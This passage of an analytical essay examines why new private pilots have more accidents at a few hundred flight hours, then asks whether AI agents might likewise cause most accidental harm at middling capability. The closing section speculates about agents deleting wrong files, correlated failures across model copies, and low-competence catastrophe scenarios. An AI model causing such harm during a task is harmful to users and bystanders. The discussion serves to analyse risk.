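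Scenario-based training, a later approach, teaches through realistic trips in which students must decide whether to go, continue or divert, instead of practising each manoeuvre separately. In related work for the FAA in the 1990s, Kochan, Jensen and colleagues used four studies of pilots' decisions to build a model of the expert pilot that might help novices decide better. Practising such decisions could reduce accidents by making students less overconfident, but it could also do so by teaching them to read the weather, plan fuel or find another airport sooner.

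Knecht and Smith had enough pilots to study accidents, but they compared types of school, not courses in judgement. Some schools follow an FAA-approved syllabus under stricter rules, while other schools and independent instructors train under looser ones. Knecht and Smith found no effect of school type, but their unadjusted counts show a large difference.

| | Looser rules: pilots with an accident | Stricter rules: pilots with an accident |
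|---|---|---|
| All pilots | 1,693 of 55,566 (3.0%) | 175 of 10,253 (1.7%) |
| No instrument rating | 980 of 34,379 (2.9%) | 56 of 3,912 (1.4%) |
| Instrument rating | 713 of 21,187 (3.4%) | 119 of 6,341 (1.9%) |

If accident rates had been equal, graduates of the stricter schools would have made up about 291 of the 1,868 accident pilots, not 175, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The difference may have disappeared because of how Knecht and Smith adjusted for risk. They estimated each pilot's risk from flight hours and added up the estimates for each group. Larger groups have larger totals, so this adjustment could have absorbed real differences in the number of accidents.

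The raw difference doesn't prove that the stricter schools work better, either. Their graduates were more likely to have an instrument rating (62% against 38%), and many were probably heading for airline jobs. The study counted only general aviation accidents, so pilots who moved to the airlines would have appeared safer. Such moves are less likely to explain the gap among pilots without the rating, but some of them may have flown little after qualifying. Even if the stricter schools do produce safer pilots, the reason could be better aircraft handling.

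A successful trial of judgement training would leave the same uncertainty. The training might have reduced accidents by improving skill, correcting misreadings of the weather or persuading pilots to fly less, without changing their confidence. A failed trial would be equally hard to interpret, because the training might not have reduced confidence.

Another problem with voluntary courses is that overconfident people are less likely to sign up. Dunning tested business students' emotional intelligence, told them their results and offered them a half-price book on improving it. In the top quarter, 64% of students wanted the book, compared with 20% in the bottom quarter. If pilots behave similarly, those who choose a course in judgement will have fewer accidents than those who don't, even if the course teaches them nothing. To test the confidence explanation, researchers would need to assign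 pilots to the course at random and measure their confidence, skill and willingness to accept difficult flights before and after.

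## Harder flights and the end of supervision

The main alternative explanation to overconfidence is mission change, in which pilots start making harder flights. A private certificate lets them make flights that an instructor would have refused or the law forbade, and some of these are riskier than anything in training. Risk would rise when pilots start making these flights and fall as their skill catches up, even if they always judged that skill correctly.

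### What changes after the checkride

Once an instructor can no longer veto their flights, people who fly for pleasure have to fly with one only for a flight review every two years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005), a letter to the FAA about weather accidents. The review consists of an hour in the air and an hour on the ground. Pilots who fly for a living also face scrutiny from employers, aircraft owners and customers.

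The flights also change. Much of a student's solo flying is landing practice near home. Passengers add weight and may give the pilot a reason not to turn back. On a longer trip, the weather has more time to change, and the pilot has to plan fuel and land at unfamiliar airports. At night, it is hard to see cloud, high ground or a field to land in if the engine fails. In a faster aircraft, the pilot has less time to think.

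Training covers only part of this. Turner writes in *Weathers Risk* that the private pilot course includes three hours of simulated instrument training, since it mainly teaches pilots to stay out of cloud. In 2005, about 12 of the 60 questions on the written test concerned weather. The NTSB pointed out that a candidate could get all of them wrong and still pass, with a score of 80% against a pass mark of 70%.

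The instrument rating improves a pilot's skill but also permits harder flights. AOPA counted 495 accidents, 317 of them fatal, between 2001 and 2010 on instrument flight plans in actual instrument conditions. Almost all the pilots held the rating, without which they couldn't legally have made the flights. Boyd and Scharf's *Deficient aeronautical decision-making contributions to fatal general aviation accidents* found that instrument-rated private pilots were over-represented more than ninefold in fatal accidents in which the pilot disregarded an icing forecast. Ice forms mostly in cloud, so pilots without the rating have fewer chances to make this mistake.

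These changes come at different times. A pilot can carry passengers on the day of the checkride but might not fly at night for months or buy a faster aircraft for years. If mission change causes a peak in risk, where that peak falls will depend on when most pilots take up the more dangerous kinds of flight.

### How easy and hard flights combine

The risk per hour for pilots at a given level of experience can be written as

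risk per hour = s × (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …)

Each base rate b is the accident rate that beginners would have on one kind of flight. Each w is the share of their hours that pilots at this level spend on that kind of flight, so the shares add up to 1. The skill factor s is 1 for beginners and falls as pilots improve.

In this invented example, the base rate is 0.5 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for easy flights and 5 for hard flights.

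| Total flight hours | Share of hours on hard flights | Average base rate | Skill factor | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 30% | 1.85 | 0.8 | 1.48 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.92 |

At 200 hours, for example, the average base rate is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.85, and multiplying by 0.8 gives 1.48. Risk per hour almost triples between 50 and 200 hours, then falls by more than a third.

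These pilots get safer on every kind of flight. The fatal accident rate on easy flights falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and then 0.2, and the rate on hard flights would fall from 5 to 4 and then 2. The overall rate rises only because pilots start making hard flights. If pilots with 200 hours spent just 3% of their time on hard flights, the added risk would outweigh the safety gained from everything they had learned since 50 hours.

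The risk peaks at around 200 hours only if pilots' share of hard flights rises quickly and then levels off while their skill keeps improving. If they spent only 8% of their time on hard flights at 200 hours, their risk would be about 0.69, lower than at 1,000 hours. Moving to harder flights therefore doesn't guarantee a peak in Craig's range.

In the example, hard flights cause none of the fatal accidents at 50 hours, 81% at 200 and 87% at 1,000. If the example is realistic, the circumstances of fatal accidents should change sharply after training but only slightly after that, which accident records could test.

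Using one skill factor for all flights is a simplification. In *Fatal Accident Rates for Instrument-Rated Private Pilots*, Shao, Guindani and Boyd (2014) found that common causes of fatal crashes included badly flown instrument approaches and disorientation in poor visibility, and stalls and mechanical failures in clear weather. Practice in clear weather may do little to prevent disorientation in cloud. If the skill gained by 200 hours reduced risk only on easy flights, the risk in the example would be 1.78 instead of 1.48.

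### Students flying alone

Craig counts 661 solo student accidents from 2012 to 2021, of which 41 (6.2%) were fatal. Among private pilots with up to 1,000 hours, 14.3% of accidents were fatal. These percentages measure how severe the accidents were, not how often they happened. If students had had another 661 accidents, all hard landings that damaged the aircraft but hurt nobody, their percentage would have halved to 3.1%, even though they would have had twice as many accidents and the same number of fatal ones.

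Students do have many accidents of this sort. Most of the student accidents Craig tabulated happened during take-off or landing, and investigators most often cited a hard landing as the cause. In an Ohio case that Craig calls typical, a student practising landings bounced twice, was too slow to abandon the attempt and hit the runway nose first, but was unhurt.

The gap in fatal accidents per pilot is much wider. Over the ten years, there was one fatal accident for every 3,900 students and one for every 320 private pilots. But the difference in hours flown could again explain the gap. With private pilots flying 67 hours a year, the two groups would have the same fatal accident rate per hour if students averaged about 5.5 solo hours a year.

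Private pilots' accidents were 2.3 times as likely to be fatal as students' accidents, a ratio that doesn't depend on how many hours each group flew. Harder flights would produce this difference, because a crash in cloud or at cruising speed is deadlier than a bad landing. But so would students' many landings per hour, which add minor accidents to their total and make their average accident less severe.

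Some of the students were hardly under supervision. Craig found accidents involving students with between 236 and 905 hours, many of whom were flying their own aircraft. Five had illegally taken passengers, and four of those accidents were fatal. In one South Dakota accident, a student was flying low with his son to check the water level in towers on nearby farms. His permission to fly solo had expired and had never covered that type of aircraft.

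According to AOPA's *What's in a name?*, more than a quarter of student solo accidents were listed in the NTSB's database as "personal" flights. Some of these flights weren't really solo, and others were unauthorised. Some of the worst accidents happened on flights the instructor had specifically told the student not to attempt. Students who obeyed their instructors probably have a better record than the totals suggest.

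AOPA gives lower figures than Craig for the share of student solo accidents that were fatal: 2.9% in 2002–2011 and 3.5% in 2012–2016. The gap may arise because they counted different flights as solo training. With an instructor on board, the figures were 10.8% and 12.1%. An instructor can keep many bad landings from becoming accidents, so fewer minor accidents happen and serious ones make up more of the total. The higher share therefore doesn't mean that instructors make flights more dangerous.

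### Accident rates in training and in personal flying

Accident rates per hour exist for instructional flying as a whole, which combines solo flights with lessons. AVweb (2024) reports a study in which the US fatal accident rate in fixed-wing training fell from 0.49 per 100,000 hours in 2000–2004 to 0.26 in 2015–2019. In Australia, *Sector safety performance* (2024), published by the aviation regulator CASA, gives a rate equivalent to 0.28 per 100,000 hours for 2014–2023.

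Personal flying has a higher fatal accident rate than training. In *Fatal General Aviation Accidents in Furtherance of Business (1996–2015)*, Burgess, Boyd and Boyd (2018) calculated a rate of about 1.0 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for recreational flights in single-engine aircraft in 1996–2000, with no significant change over the next five years. That is about twice the American training rate of the early 2000s. Australian figures for accidents of all severities show a similar pattern. The ATSB, Australia's accident investigator, lists pleasure flying and personal transport among the activities with the highest accident rates from 2014 to 2019. Training had a lower rate than most other general aviation, according to Australian Flying's *Training accidents on the decline* (2026).

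These rates fit the invented example fairly well, but they don't show how supervision works. An instructor can keep a student away from hard flights, which reduces w in the formula. An instructor can also make a given flight safer by checking the fuel or taking the controls. If that added safety is large, risk would rise after the checkride even for a pilot who kept making the same flights.

One way to measure the total effect would be to compare the accident rate per hour in the last 20 solo hours before the checkride with the rate in the first 20 hours after it. Skill can't change much in so short a time. NTSB and FAA files don't contain the flight hours this requires, but flight schools' records might.

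### What causes fatal accidents

If new private pilots die mainly on kinds of flight that students don't make, we might expect them to die from different causes than students too. *Loss of Control Leads GA Fatalities, NTSB Data Shows* (Walsh, 2026) describes an analysis by the company Aviation Performance Solutions of 10,034 American fixed-wing accidents from 2016 to 2025. Loss of control in flight accounted for 15% of the accidents but 44% of the 2,844 deaths, while loss of control on the ground accounted for 19% of the accidents and 1% of the deaths.

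Loss of control in flight caused 46% of deaths in personal flying and 47% in instructional flying. This similarity is only weak evidence against mission change, because the shares would be just as similar if personal flying had twice as many deaths per hour from every cause.

The "loss of control" label also covers both easy and hard flights. An FAA presentation on loss of control includes the fatal crash of a Beechcraft on approach to Carlsbad, California. The cloud base was at 100 feet and visibility was a quarter of a mile, both below the minimums for the approach. The pilot had about 900 hours but had earned an instrument rating only two months earlier and had received no instrument training in that aircraft. The crash counts as a loss of control, but the pilot was also clearly using a new privilege on a very hard flight.

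The same FAA presentation attributes 250 fatal accidents in personal flying in 2007–2009 to loss of control in flight, 75 to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground or an obstacle, and 45 to unintended flight into cloud or poor visibility. Counts like these would test mission change better if they were also broken down by the pilot's hours, the length of the trip and whether it was dark.

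Weather can account for more of the deaths than the figure of 45 suggests. The NTSB found that accidents in poor visibility, including those on instrument flights, were 6% of general aviation accidents but caused more than a quarter of the deaths. The earlier calculation for visual flights into bad weather gave pilots in Craig's range about a third more fatal accidents than beginners. On the same assumptions, this broader group of accidents would give them about twice as many deaths per hour as beginners. Harder weather could therefore produce a substantial peak in deaths but a barely visible one in accidents of all kinds.

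### Business trips

Burgess and colleagues found that the fatal accident rate was between three and six times lower for pilots who fly themselves to business meetings than for those who fly for pleasure. They had expected the business flights to have a worse record, since a fixed schedule can force a pilot to fly at night, in bad weather or over long distances. In 1996–2000, the rate was 0.34 per 100,000 hours for business flights and 1.01 for recreational flights. The study excluded accidents in which a hired professional was flying.

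The business pilots were more experienced. Those in fatal accidents had a median of 1,008 total hours, compared with 511 for recreational pilots, and 73% had an instrument rating, compared with 51%. In the formula, a low skill factor may have more than offset the harder flights. In the invented example, too, pilots with 1,000 hours make more hard flights than those with 200 but have fewer accidents.

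The size of the gap is still a problem for a simple version of the mission-change explanation. If business pilots had half the skill factor of recreational pilots, a rate one-third as high would mean that their flights were easier on average, not harder. Burgess and colleagues can't rule this out, because they didn't measure how much business flying is at night or in cloud. Some of the gap may also come from misclassification. If investigators recorded business trips as personal when they couldn't find out the purpose, the business rate would be too low.

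On business flights, 33% of accidents were fatal, compared with 22% on recreational flights. More than half of the business accidents outside daylight were fatal, compared with about a quarter of those in daylight. Accidents at night therefore seem to be deadlier, but these figures don't show how often night flights have accidents.

### Pilots choose their own flights

Overconfidence may itself cause mission change, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. In the invented example, a two-hour hard flight gives a pilot with 200 hours about a 1 in 12,500 chance of a fatal accident. A pilot who knows this and flies to a family wedding anyway isn't overconfident. Another pilot might make the same flight only because they believe the chance is 1 in 125,000, the same as for an easy flight. The accident records would look the same for both pilots.

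Adjusting for the kind of flight can hide an effect of overconfidence. If overconfident pilots are in more danger only because they choose harder flights, a study that compares them with other pilots on equally hard flights will find no difference, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that confidence doesn't matter.

A better approach is to first compare pilots of different experience on the same kind of flight. If mission change fully explains the peak, risk should fall with experience on every kind of flight, and the peak should appear only when all flights are combined. If a peak remained among, say, night flights of 100 miles, it would need another explanation, such as pilots with 200 hours turning back later than those with 60.

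The researcher would also have to ask pilots before departure how dangerous they thought the flight was. If pilots with 200 hours took harder flights but estimated the danger correctly, overconfidence couldn't explain their choice. If they underestimated it, the researcher could tell some of them the true risk and see whether they still went.

Even comparing pilots on the same kind of flight has a weakness, because those who choose hard flights early may be unusual. According to the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand, visual pilots who deliberately enter cloud have often done it before and tolerate more risk than others. Most who enter cloud survive. ATSB's *VFR into IMC involving a Van’s RV-7, Scone, New South Wales* gives 116 reported cases in Australia between 2015 and 2025, 13 of them fatal.

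A pilot with 100 hours who flies in marginal weather may be one of the boldest pilots with that little experience, while a pilot with 800 hours in the same weather may be fairly typical. Comparing the two would then make experience appear to reduce risk more than it does. Researchers could partly avoid this by studying flights on which the weather turned bad despite a good forecast, since those pilots hadn't chosen a hard flight.

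### Comparing pilots in the same weather

The NTSB's *Risk Factors Associated with Weather-Related General Aviation Accidents* comes closest to the right comparison. Between August 2003 and April 2004, investigators collected data on 72 accidents in cloud, poor visibility or marginal weather. They looked for flights that had been within 30 miles and 30 minutes of each accident and hadn't crashed. These flights also had to match the accident flight's rules (visual or instrument) and its number and type of engines.

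The investigators used tracking software to find instrument flights and contacted nearby airports to find visual flights. Every pilot they reached agreed to take part, which gave 135 flights for comparison.

The pilots in the accidents averaged 1,300 total flight hours and the others averaged 2,270, according to Turner. But when the NTSB sorted the pilots into bands of under 500, 500–1,500, 1,500–3,000 and over 3,000 hours, the two groups didn't differ significantly. Flight hours also didn't significantly help predict accidents in a statistical model that considered nine factors together (p = .788).

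Two other factors in the model are more relevant to mission change. Pilots without an instrument rating had 4.8 times the odds of an accident, and flights planned for more than 300 nautical miles had 4.6 times the odds of shorter ones. The distance result suggests that long trips are more dangerous than shorter ones in the same weather, though it was only just statistically significant (p = .049).

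Among pilots flying in the same weather, those with an instrument rating had lower odds of crashing. But pilots with the rating fly in bad weather more often, and Turner reports that they made up 68% of the pilots in the accidents, compared with 51% of active pilots. Without the comparison flights, the rating would appear to make weather accidents more likely.

The study is much less informative about Craig's range. Its lowest band includes everyone from students to pilots with 499 hours, so a peak at 200 hours could easily go unseen. Narrower bands wouldn't have helped much, because pilots with 50 to 350 hours would have had only about 14 of these accidents if their share was the same as their share of the fatal accidents on *Risk by experience*.

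The NTSB found that pilots who had earned their first certificate after age 25 had between 3.4 and 4.8 times the accident risk of those who had started younger. The agency suggested this might be because people who start young often want a flying career, which brings more training and oversight. But whether the flight was paid, a more direct measure of oversight, wasn't statistically significant in the model (p = .152).

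If mission change is the explanation, pilots must also get better at hard flights with experience, or the risk wouldn't fall again. The NTSB cites a survey by Barbara Burian in which pilots with more total hours knew no more about weather than others with the same level of certificate. She concluded that pilots generally need formal training to learn about weather. If they also need it to make better decisions in the air, those who never train further may remain at high risk in bad weather long after 350 hours.

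### Engine failures as a comparison group

O'Hare and Owen's *Cross-Country VFR Accidents* offers another way to compare pilots on similar flights. This is the New Zealand study in which weather accidents happened closer to the destination than other accidents did. It divides 77 crashes into 31 that followed a sudden event, usually an engine failure, and 46 in which the pilot had been in control of a working aircraft. Engines fail regardless of who is flying, so the pilots in the first group should roughly represent everyone who makes such trips.

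Total flight hours didn't differ significantly between the groups. If pilots with a few hundred hours were especially prone to bad decisions or poor handling on cross-country flights, the 46 crashes should have included more of them. The pilots in those crashes were about nine years younger and had flown more in the previous 90 days (an average of 60 hours, compared with 32), though the difference in recent flying narrowly missed statistical significance.

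O'Hare and Owen argue that more flying can't be the only reason these pilots crashed, because it would have exposed them to more engine failures too. But the kind of flying they did might be part of the reason. Among the 46, the pilots who flew visually into cloud were the youngest and had done the most recent flying. Busy young pilots may make more trips in doubtful weather, which wouldn't increase their share of engine failures.

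The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of experience. The researchers started with 1,308 reports and found 238 possible cross-country crashes, but most of those crash records lacked the departure point or destination. The engine failures are also an imperfect comparison group, because a skilled pilot can often land safely after one and so never appears among the crashes. If inexperienced pilots crash more often after an engine failure, they will be over-represented in the comparison group, which could hide a similar excess among the other crashes.

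The distances support one part of the mission-change explanation. The weather crashes happened an average of 92 nautical miles from the departure airport, compared with 50 for the crashes from loss of control or collision. Students practising landings at their home airport are rarely exposed to the kind of weather a pilot can meet an hour into a trip.

### Airline pilots in light aircraft

*A Comparison of General Aviation Accidents Involving Airline Pilots* compares off-duty airline pilots with instrument-rated private pilots, both flying light aircraft. In poor visibility, loss of control in flight caused 40% of the private pilots' fatal accidents and none of the airline pilots'. This suggests that training and experience can almost eliminate one of the main dangers of hard flights. But these figures are shares of fatal accidents, not rates per hour in cloud. Airline pilots also train regularly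 for these conditions, so the result can't show how much safer a private pilot would become just by flying more.

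## Pilots who quit, die or turn professional

Accident rates could fall after a peak even if no pilot became safer. Many pilots with 200 flight hours will never reach 1,000, and if the most dangerous are the least likely to get there, average risk will be lower at 1,000 hours. This is selection, in which a group's average changes because its membership changes.

Knecht's reasons why accident counts fall at higher hours include pilots giving up flying, turning professional and gaining an instrument rating. Pilots may also die in accidents, but Knecht does not list this as a reason.

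Knecht separately notes that pilots differ in innate skill. Selection depends on such differences, because if all pilots were equally dangerous, the departure of some wouldn't change the average risk among the rest.

### Deaths

Suppose a fifth of new private pilots are careless and have 5 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, while the rest are careful and have 0.5. These rates are made up, and they don't change as pilots gain hours. The average for new pilots is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 1.40 per 100,000 hours.

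Over 1,000 hours of flying, a careless pilot has about a 4.9% chance of dying and a careful one about 0.5%. Deaths therefore reduce the share of careless pilots only from 20% to 19.3%, and the average falls to 1.37. The table shows this and several other cases for a starting group of 1,000 pilots.

| Who leaves | Careless pilots left | Careful pilots left | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
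| Nobody | 200 | 800 | 1.40 |
| Those who die within 1,000 hours | 190 | 796 | 1.37 |
| Half the careless and a fifth of the careful quit | 100 | 640 | 1.11 |
| The same, plus deaths among those who stay | 95 | 637 | 1.08 |
| Half of each group quit | 100 | 400 | 1.40 |
| A fifth of the careless and half the careful quit | 160 | 400 | 1.79 |

A simple formula gives the effect of deaths for any mix of pilots whose individual risks stay constant:

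fall in average risk ≈ variance of risk between pilots × hours flown

In the example, the standard deviation of risk is 1.8 per 100,000 hours. Squaring it and multiplying by 1,000 ÷ 100,000 gives a fall of about 0.03.

Deaths would matter much more if a few pilots were extremely dangerous. If 1% of pilots had 100 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours and the rest had 0.4, the average would again start at 1.40, but after 1,000 hours it would be about 0.77, because 63% of the dangerous pilots would have died. This example assumes a 250-fold difference in risk between pilots. The largest differences in the NTSB's weather study were about fivefold.

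On Knecht's curve for pilots without an instrument rating, the accident rate more than halves between 500 and 2,000 hours. If the differences in risk between pilots are of a more ordinary size, fatal accidents are too rare to explain that fall.

### How many pilots stop flying

Far more pilots quit than die. Booze (1972), in *Attrition from active airman status during 1970*, reported that about 17% of American pilots left active flying a year. In Knecht's data, pilots without an instrument rating flew an average of 67 hours a year. If the pilots in the example fly that much, about one in 1,070 will have a fatal accident each year. At Booze's rate, about 180 pilots would leave for each one who had a fatal accident.

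A pilot who flies 67 hours a year takes four and a half years to cross Craig's zone. If 17% of pilots left every year, only 43% of those who entered the zone would still be flying at the end of it. This estimate is rough, because Booze's figure covers pilots of every kind and the true rate probably varies with experience.

According to AOPA, 70 to 80% of student pilots drop out before earning a certificate. Anderson estimates in *Looking up* that fewer than half of students finish, and that 30 to 40% of certificated pilots fly rarely or not at all.

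It is harder to find out when new private pilots stop flying. The FAA's count of "active" pilots is little help because it means pilots with a valid medical certificate, as *An Analysis of the U.S. Pilot Population From 1983-2005* (Rogers, Véronneau and colleagues, 2009) explains. Since 2008, a private pilot under 40 who gave up the day after a medical could have counted as active for another five years. British records are no better. Asked how many recent private licences had lapsed, the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA (2018), replied that it held no such figures because the licences are valid for life and only the ratings and medical certificates need renewing.

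In *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification*, Childs, Spears and Prophet (1983) started with 42 FAA employees who had recently become private pilots. Only 21 were available for the last flight test, two years after the checkride. On average, those 21 had last flown more than five months earlier, and they had done most of their flying since the checkride in the first year. New pilots can evidently stop flying quite soon, but these pilots had flown mostly for other FAA research projects, so they may have stopped when the projects ended.

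### Whether dangerous pilots are more likely to quit

Quitting lowers the average risk of the remaining pilots only if dangerous pilots are more likely to quit. In the example, average risk stays at 1.40 if half of each group leaves, but falls to 1.11 if half the careless pilots and a fifth of the careful ones leave.

One reason to expect this is that careless pilots have more narrow escapes, and a bad fright might persuade them to quit. But careful pilots may be more easily frightened. If half of the careful pilots quit and only a fifth of the careless ones do, the average rises to 1.79.

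Accidents alone wouldn't frighten off enough pilots to make much difference. If every accident ended a pilot's flying career, and there were six accidents of all kinds for every fatal one (close to the ratio in AOPA's figures for 2024), the average after 1,000 hours would still be about 1.22 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours. Near misses could have a larger effect because they are more common, but nobody keeps a full record of them.

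The reasons pilots give for quitting have little to do with safety. Booze concluded that disenchantment and money were probably the most important causes, and that medical problems contributed little. AOPA surveyed 300 active pilots and 300 who had stopped, and both groups most often named cost as their greatest challenge. Those who had stopped earned slightly less and were slightly more likely to be married with children, but AOPA found the two groups surprisingly similar. In its account of the survey, AOPA doesn't mention how safely either group had flown. Some of the pilots Booze counted as disenchanted might also have quit because they were frightened.

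Dangerous pilots may also not realise they are dangerous. Before each flight test, Childs and colleagues asked pilots to predict how well they would do. Eight months after the checkride, the pilots predicted their overall performance moderately well but were poor at predicting which tasks they would do badly.

The pilots who keep flying may instead be safer than average. Active pilots in AOPA's survey held about 25% more ratings than those who had stopped. The extra training may have made them safer, or careful people may be more likely to seek it.

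Quitting could therefore explain part of the fall in accident rates, but it could explain all of it only if careless pilots were much more likely to quit than careful ones. If a fifth of the careful pilots in the example quit, 85% of the careless ones would have to quit to halve the average accident rate.

Some pilots also return to flying. Of those who had stopped, 47% told AOPA they fully expected to fly again, and another 40% said they would like to. A pilot who returns after ten years has the same total hours as before but is out of practice. Such pilots would raise the accident rate at higher hours and partly hide the effect of selection.

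### Hours flown for pay

Pilots who turn professional can lower the accident rate even if they stay in the data. Suppose a private pilot with 300 hours joins an airline, flies 450 hours a year at work and still flies 50 hours a year in a light aircraft. After two years the pilot has 1,300 hours, but only 100 of the 1,000 added hours were private flying. A pilot who also started with 300 hours but flew only 50 hours a year, all privately, would take 20 years to reach the same total.

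A pilot who joins an airline may be no safer in a light aircraft than before. But if a researcher divides general aviation accidents by all hours flown, a private accident rate of 1.40 per 100,000 hours will appear to be 0.14. Counting the pilot's airline accidents as well would raise that figure only slightly because, according to Knecht, the fatal accident rate in general aviation is about 40 times that of large airlines.

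Enough pilots hold professional qualifications for this to matter. AVweb's *FAA Pilot Population Climbs Again In 2025* lists 118,314 commercial and 181,742 airline-qualified pilots. Anderson estimates that there are roughly 500,000 American pilots, excluding students, so about three fifths hold one of these qualifications, though some of those don't fly for a living.

Paid flying can't explain a fall in the accident rate that starts below 250 hours, the minimum for a commercial certificate. It can't fully explain the lower rate at higher hours either. In the FAA's data from 1976 to 1988, experienced, active pilots had a lower rate even among holders of private pilots' medical certificates.

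Professional flying may also make people safer through training and practice, which is a different effect from selection. Employers and regulators remove some pilots too. According to Rogers and colleagues, Li and Baker used such removals to explain why the accident rate of commuter and air-taxi pilots didn't change significantly between their late forties and late fifties. Pilots whose health had declined most would have failed their medicals, so those still flying were unusually fit, which is called the healthy worker effect. Individual pilots could have been getting worse while the average of those still flying stayed the same.

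### Gaining an instrument rating

A pilot who earns an instrument rating leaves the unrated group. FLYING's *What FAA Data Shows About Student Pilots and a Younger Pilot Population* reports 355,473 instrument-rated pilots in 2025, about 70% of Anderson's total, so most pilots who keep flying probably earn the rating.

The accident rate per pilot in the unrated group will fall if the busiest pilots leave it. Suppose that 60% of the pilots in a band fly 60 hours a year, the rest fly 150, and all of them have 8.5 accidents per 100,000 hours. The band has 8.2 accidents per 1,000 pilots a year. If all the busier pilots earn the rating, the rate among the remaining pilots drops to 5.1, although each hour of flying is as dangerous as before.

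When pilots earn an instrument rating and leave the unrated group, that group's accidents per hour could rise or fall. If careful pilots are more likely to get the rating, the unrated group becomes more dangerous as it shrinks. If the rating appeals mainly to pilots who want to make long trips in poor weather, those who remain may be safer than average. The training itself can also help. In the study by Childs and colleagues, pilots who took instrument training soon after the checkride lost their skills more slowly.

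But gaining an instrument rating can't be the main reason for the fall. On Knecht's curves, the accident rate also falls among instrument-rated pilots, who can't leave their group by gaining the rating. And accidents per hour fell with experience in the 1976–1980 data, which combined pilots with and without the rating.

### Why selection has trouble with the rise

Fatal accidents remove dangerous pilots faster than careful ones, so deaths can only lower the average accident rate among those who remain. Hours flown for pay also lower the average. For changes in who is flying to explain the rise before the peak, careful pilots would have to quit sooner than careless ones, or more dangerous pilots would have to join.

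In the example, quitting alone would match the 2.6-fold rise in Knecht's per-pilot rate only if 89% of the careful pilots quit while every careless pilot kept flying, which is hard to believe.

Inactive pilots in the lowest bands are a more plausible explanation. Rogers and colleagues describe a study of 4,491 accidents from 1974 in which Booze suggested something similar about age. Booze thought older pilots seemed to be at greater risk because many younger pilots flew little or not at all, which lowered the accident rate for their age group.

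If careful students drop out of training more often than careless ones, that could help explain why private pilots have more accidents than students. For example, if 60% of careless students and 80% of careful ones dropped out, the overall dropout rate would be 76%, within AOPA's range, and average risk among those who qualified would be 2.00 instead of 1.40. This couldn't explain the rise on Knecht's curves, because Knecht left students out.

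### Following the same pilots

A snapshot compares different pilots at different levels of experience. To separate selection from learning, researchers would have to follow the same pilots from their checkrides onward and record how much they flew each year, what kinds of flights they made and when they stopped.

Researchers could then check how safe the pilots who reached 1,000 hours had been at 200. If selection explained the whole fall in risk, these pilots would already have been as safe at 200 hours as they were at 1,000. If learning explained it all, they would have been about as dangerous at 200 hours as the pilots who later quit.

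This comparison wouldn't work with fatal accidents, because every pilot who reached 1,000 hours would have survived until then, however recklessly they had flown. Minor accidents would work better, although some pilots quit flying after one. Regular flight tests would avoid both problems.

Childs and colleagues ran such tests on a small scale. The pilots who took the last test had averaged about 73 hours at the checkride and now averaged 162, which is well inside Craig's killing zone. All of them had lost skill despite the extra hours, which is evidence against treating flight hours as a measure of skill. A snapshot might also have shown that pilots with 162 hours flew worse than those with 73, but it couldn't have ruled out that they had always been worse. The study didn't measure accidents. Half the original pilots were missing by the end, so the average loss of skill for the whole group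 might have been different.

A much larger study would need at least two dated records of each pilot's total hours, which Knecht says researchers rarely have. But following enough pilots is feasible. Booze (1973) tracked about 306,000 of them to the end of 1969 for a study of their health, *Prevalence and incidence of disease among airmen medically certified during 1965*. At the accident rate in Knecht's data, a group that size would have about 1,800 accidents a year.

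## What each explanation predicts for AI agents

AI agents might cause the most accidents when they are good enough for people to give them serious work but not yet reliable at it. Weaker agents would get few chances to do damage, and stronger ones would make fewer mistakes. An accident here means serious harm caused by an agent's mistake during a task, not harm that a user intended or that the agent pursued as its own goal.

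Such a peak, followed by a fall, would support the argument that an accidental catastrophe is unlikely, provided that agents near the peak can't yet do catastrophic damage. The argument is that causing a catastrophe takes great ability, and an agent with that much ability would hardly ever make a serious mistake.

A reader commenting on the online post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* predicts roughly this pattern. The reader suspects that the first AI systems with general human-level ability may be good engineers but bad strategists, and that mistakes will almost disappear at some extreme level of intelligence, because such a system could test its plans in accurate simulations. The one exception, in the reader's view, is a system smarter than itself, which it couldn't simulate without building. The reader gives no evidence of where the fall in mistakes would begin.

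A catastrophe may not require great ability. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that most stories of AI disaster need a brilliant AI only because they assume fairly competent human defenders, and that a moderately capable AI might be enough against careless people. The essay is mainly about AI systems with bad goals, but the point applies to accidents too, since an agent that already has the password to a power grid's controls doesn't need the skill to break in.

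People may also hand over serious work before an agent is ready for it. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, which rejects a similar argument about AI companies, cites a July 2025 news story that the chatbot Grok had won a US Defense Department contract while its most advanced version was still calling itself Adolf Hitler. The contract alone doesn't show how important the chatbot's tasks were, but its obvious faults evidently didn't prevent the sale.

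### Where pilots and AI agents differ

Flight hours measure experience, and a pilot's skill can decline even as hours accumulate, as it did in the flight tests by Childs and colleagues. An AI agent's capability is its measured success on tests, which is much closer to skill. A peak in danger at middling capability would therefore be more surprising than Craig's killing zone, because agents would have become more dangerous as they got measurably better at their work.

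A pilot is the same person at 600 hours as at 60, but an AI developer usually replaces one model with another, which may have faults the old one lacked. A model doesn't normally learn from the tasks it carries out, although its developer can use records of them to train a successor. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, describes how the driverless taxi company Waymo improved its cars this way, using data from real roads. The company accumulates the experience, and each new model benefits from it.

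Pilots can die in their own crashes, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. When an agent deletes the wrong files, the loss falls on the user or strangers. The developer may lose customers or face a lawsuit, but any caution the agent has must come from its training and instructions.

Pilots also make their mistakes separately, while every copy of a model has the same faults. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, warns that one bad update could cause failures across financial systems at the same time. An average of ten accidents a year could therefore mean about ten every year, or a thousand at once in one year out of a hundred and none in the others.

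### Overconfidence on the same tasks

If overconfidence causes a peak, the peak should appear even when weak, middling and strong agents attempt the same tasks with the same permissions. A harmful error requires the agent to attempt a task instead of stopping or asking for help, get it wrong, and miss the mistake:

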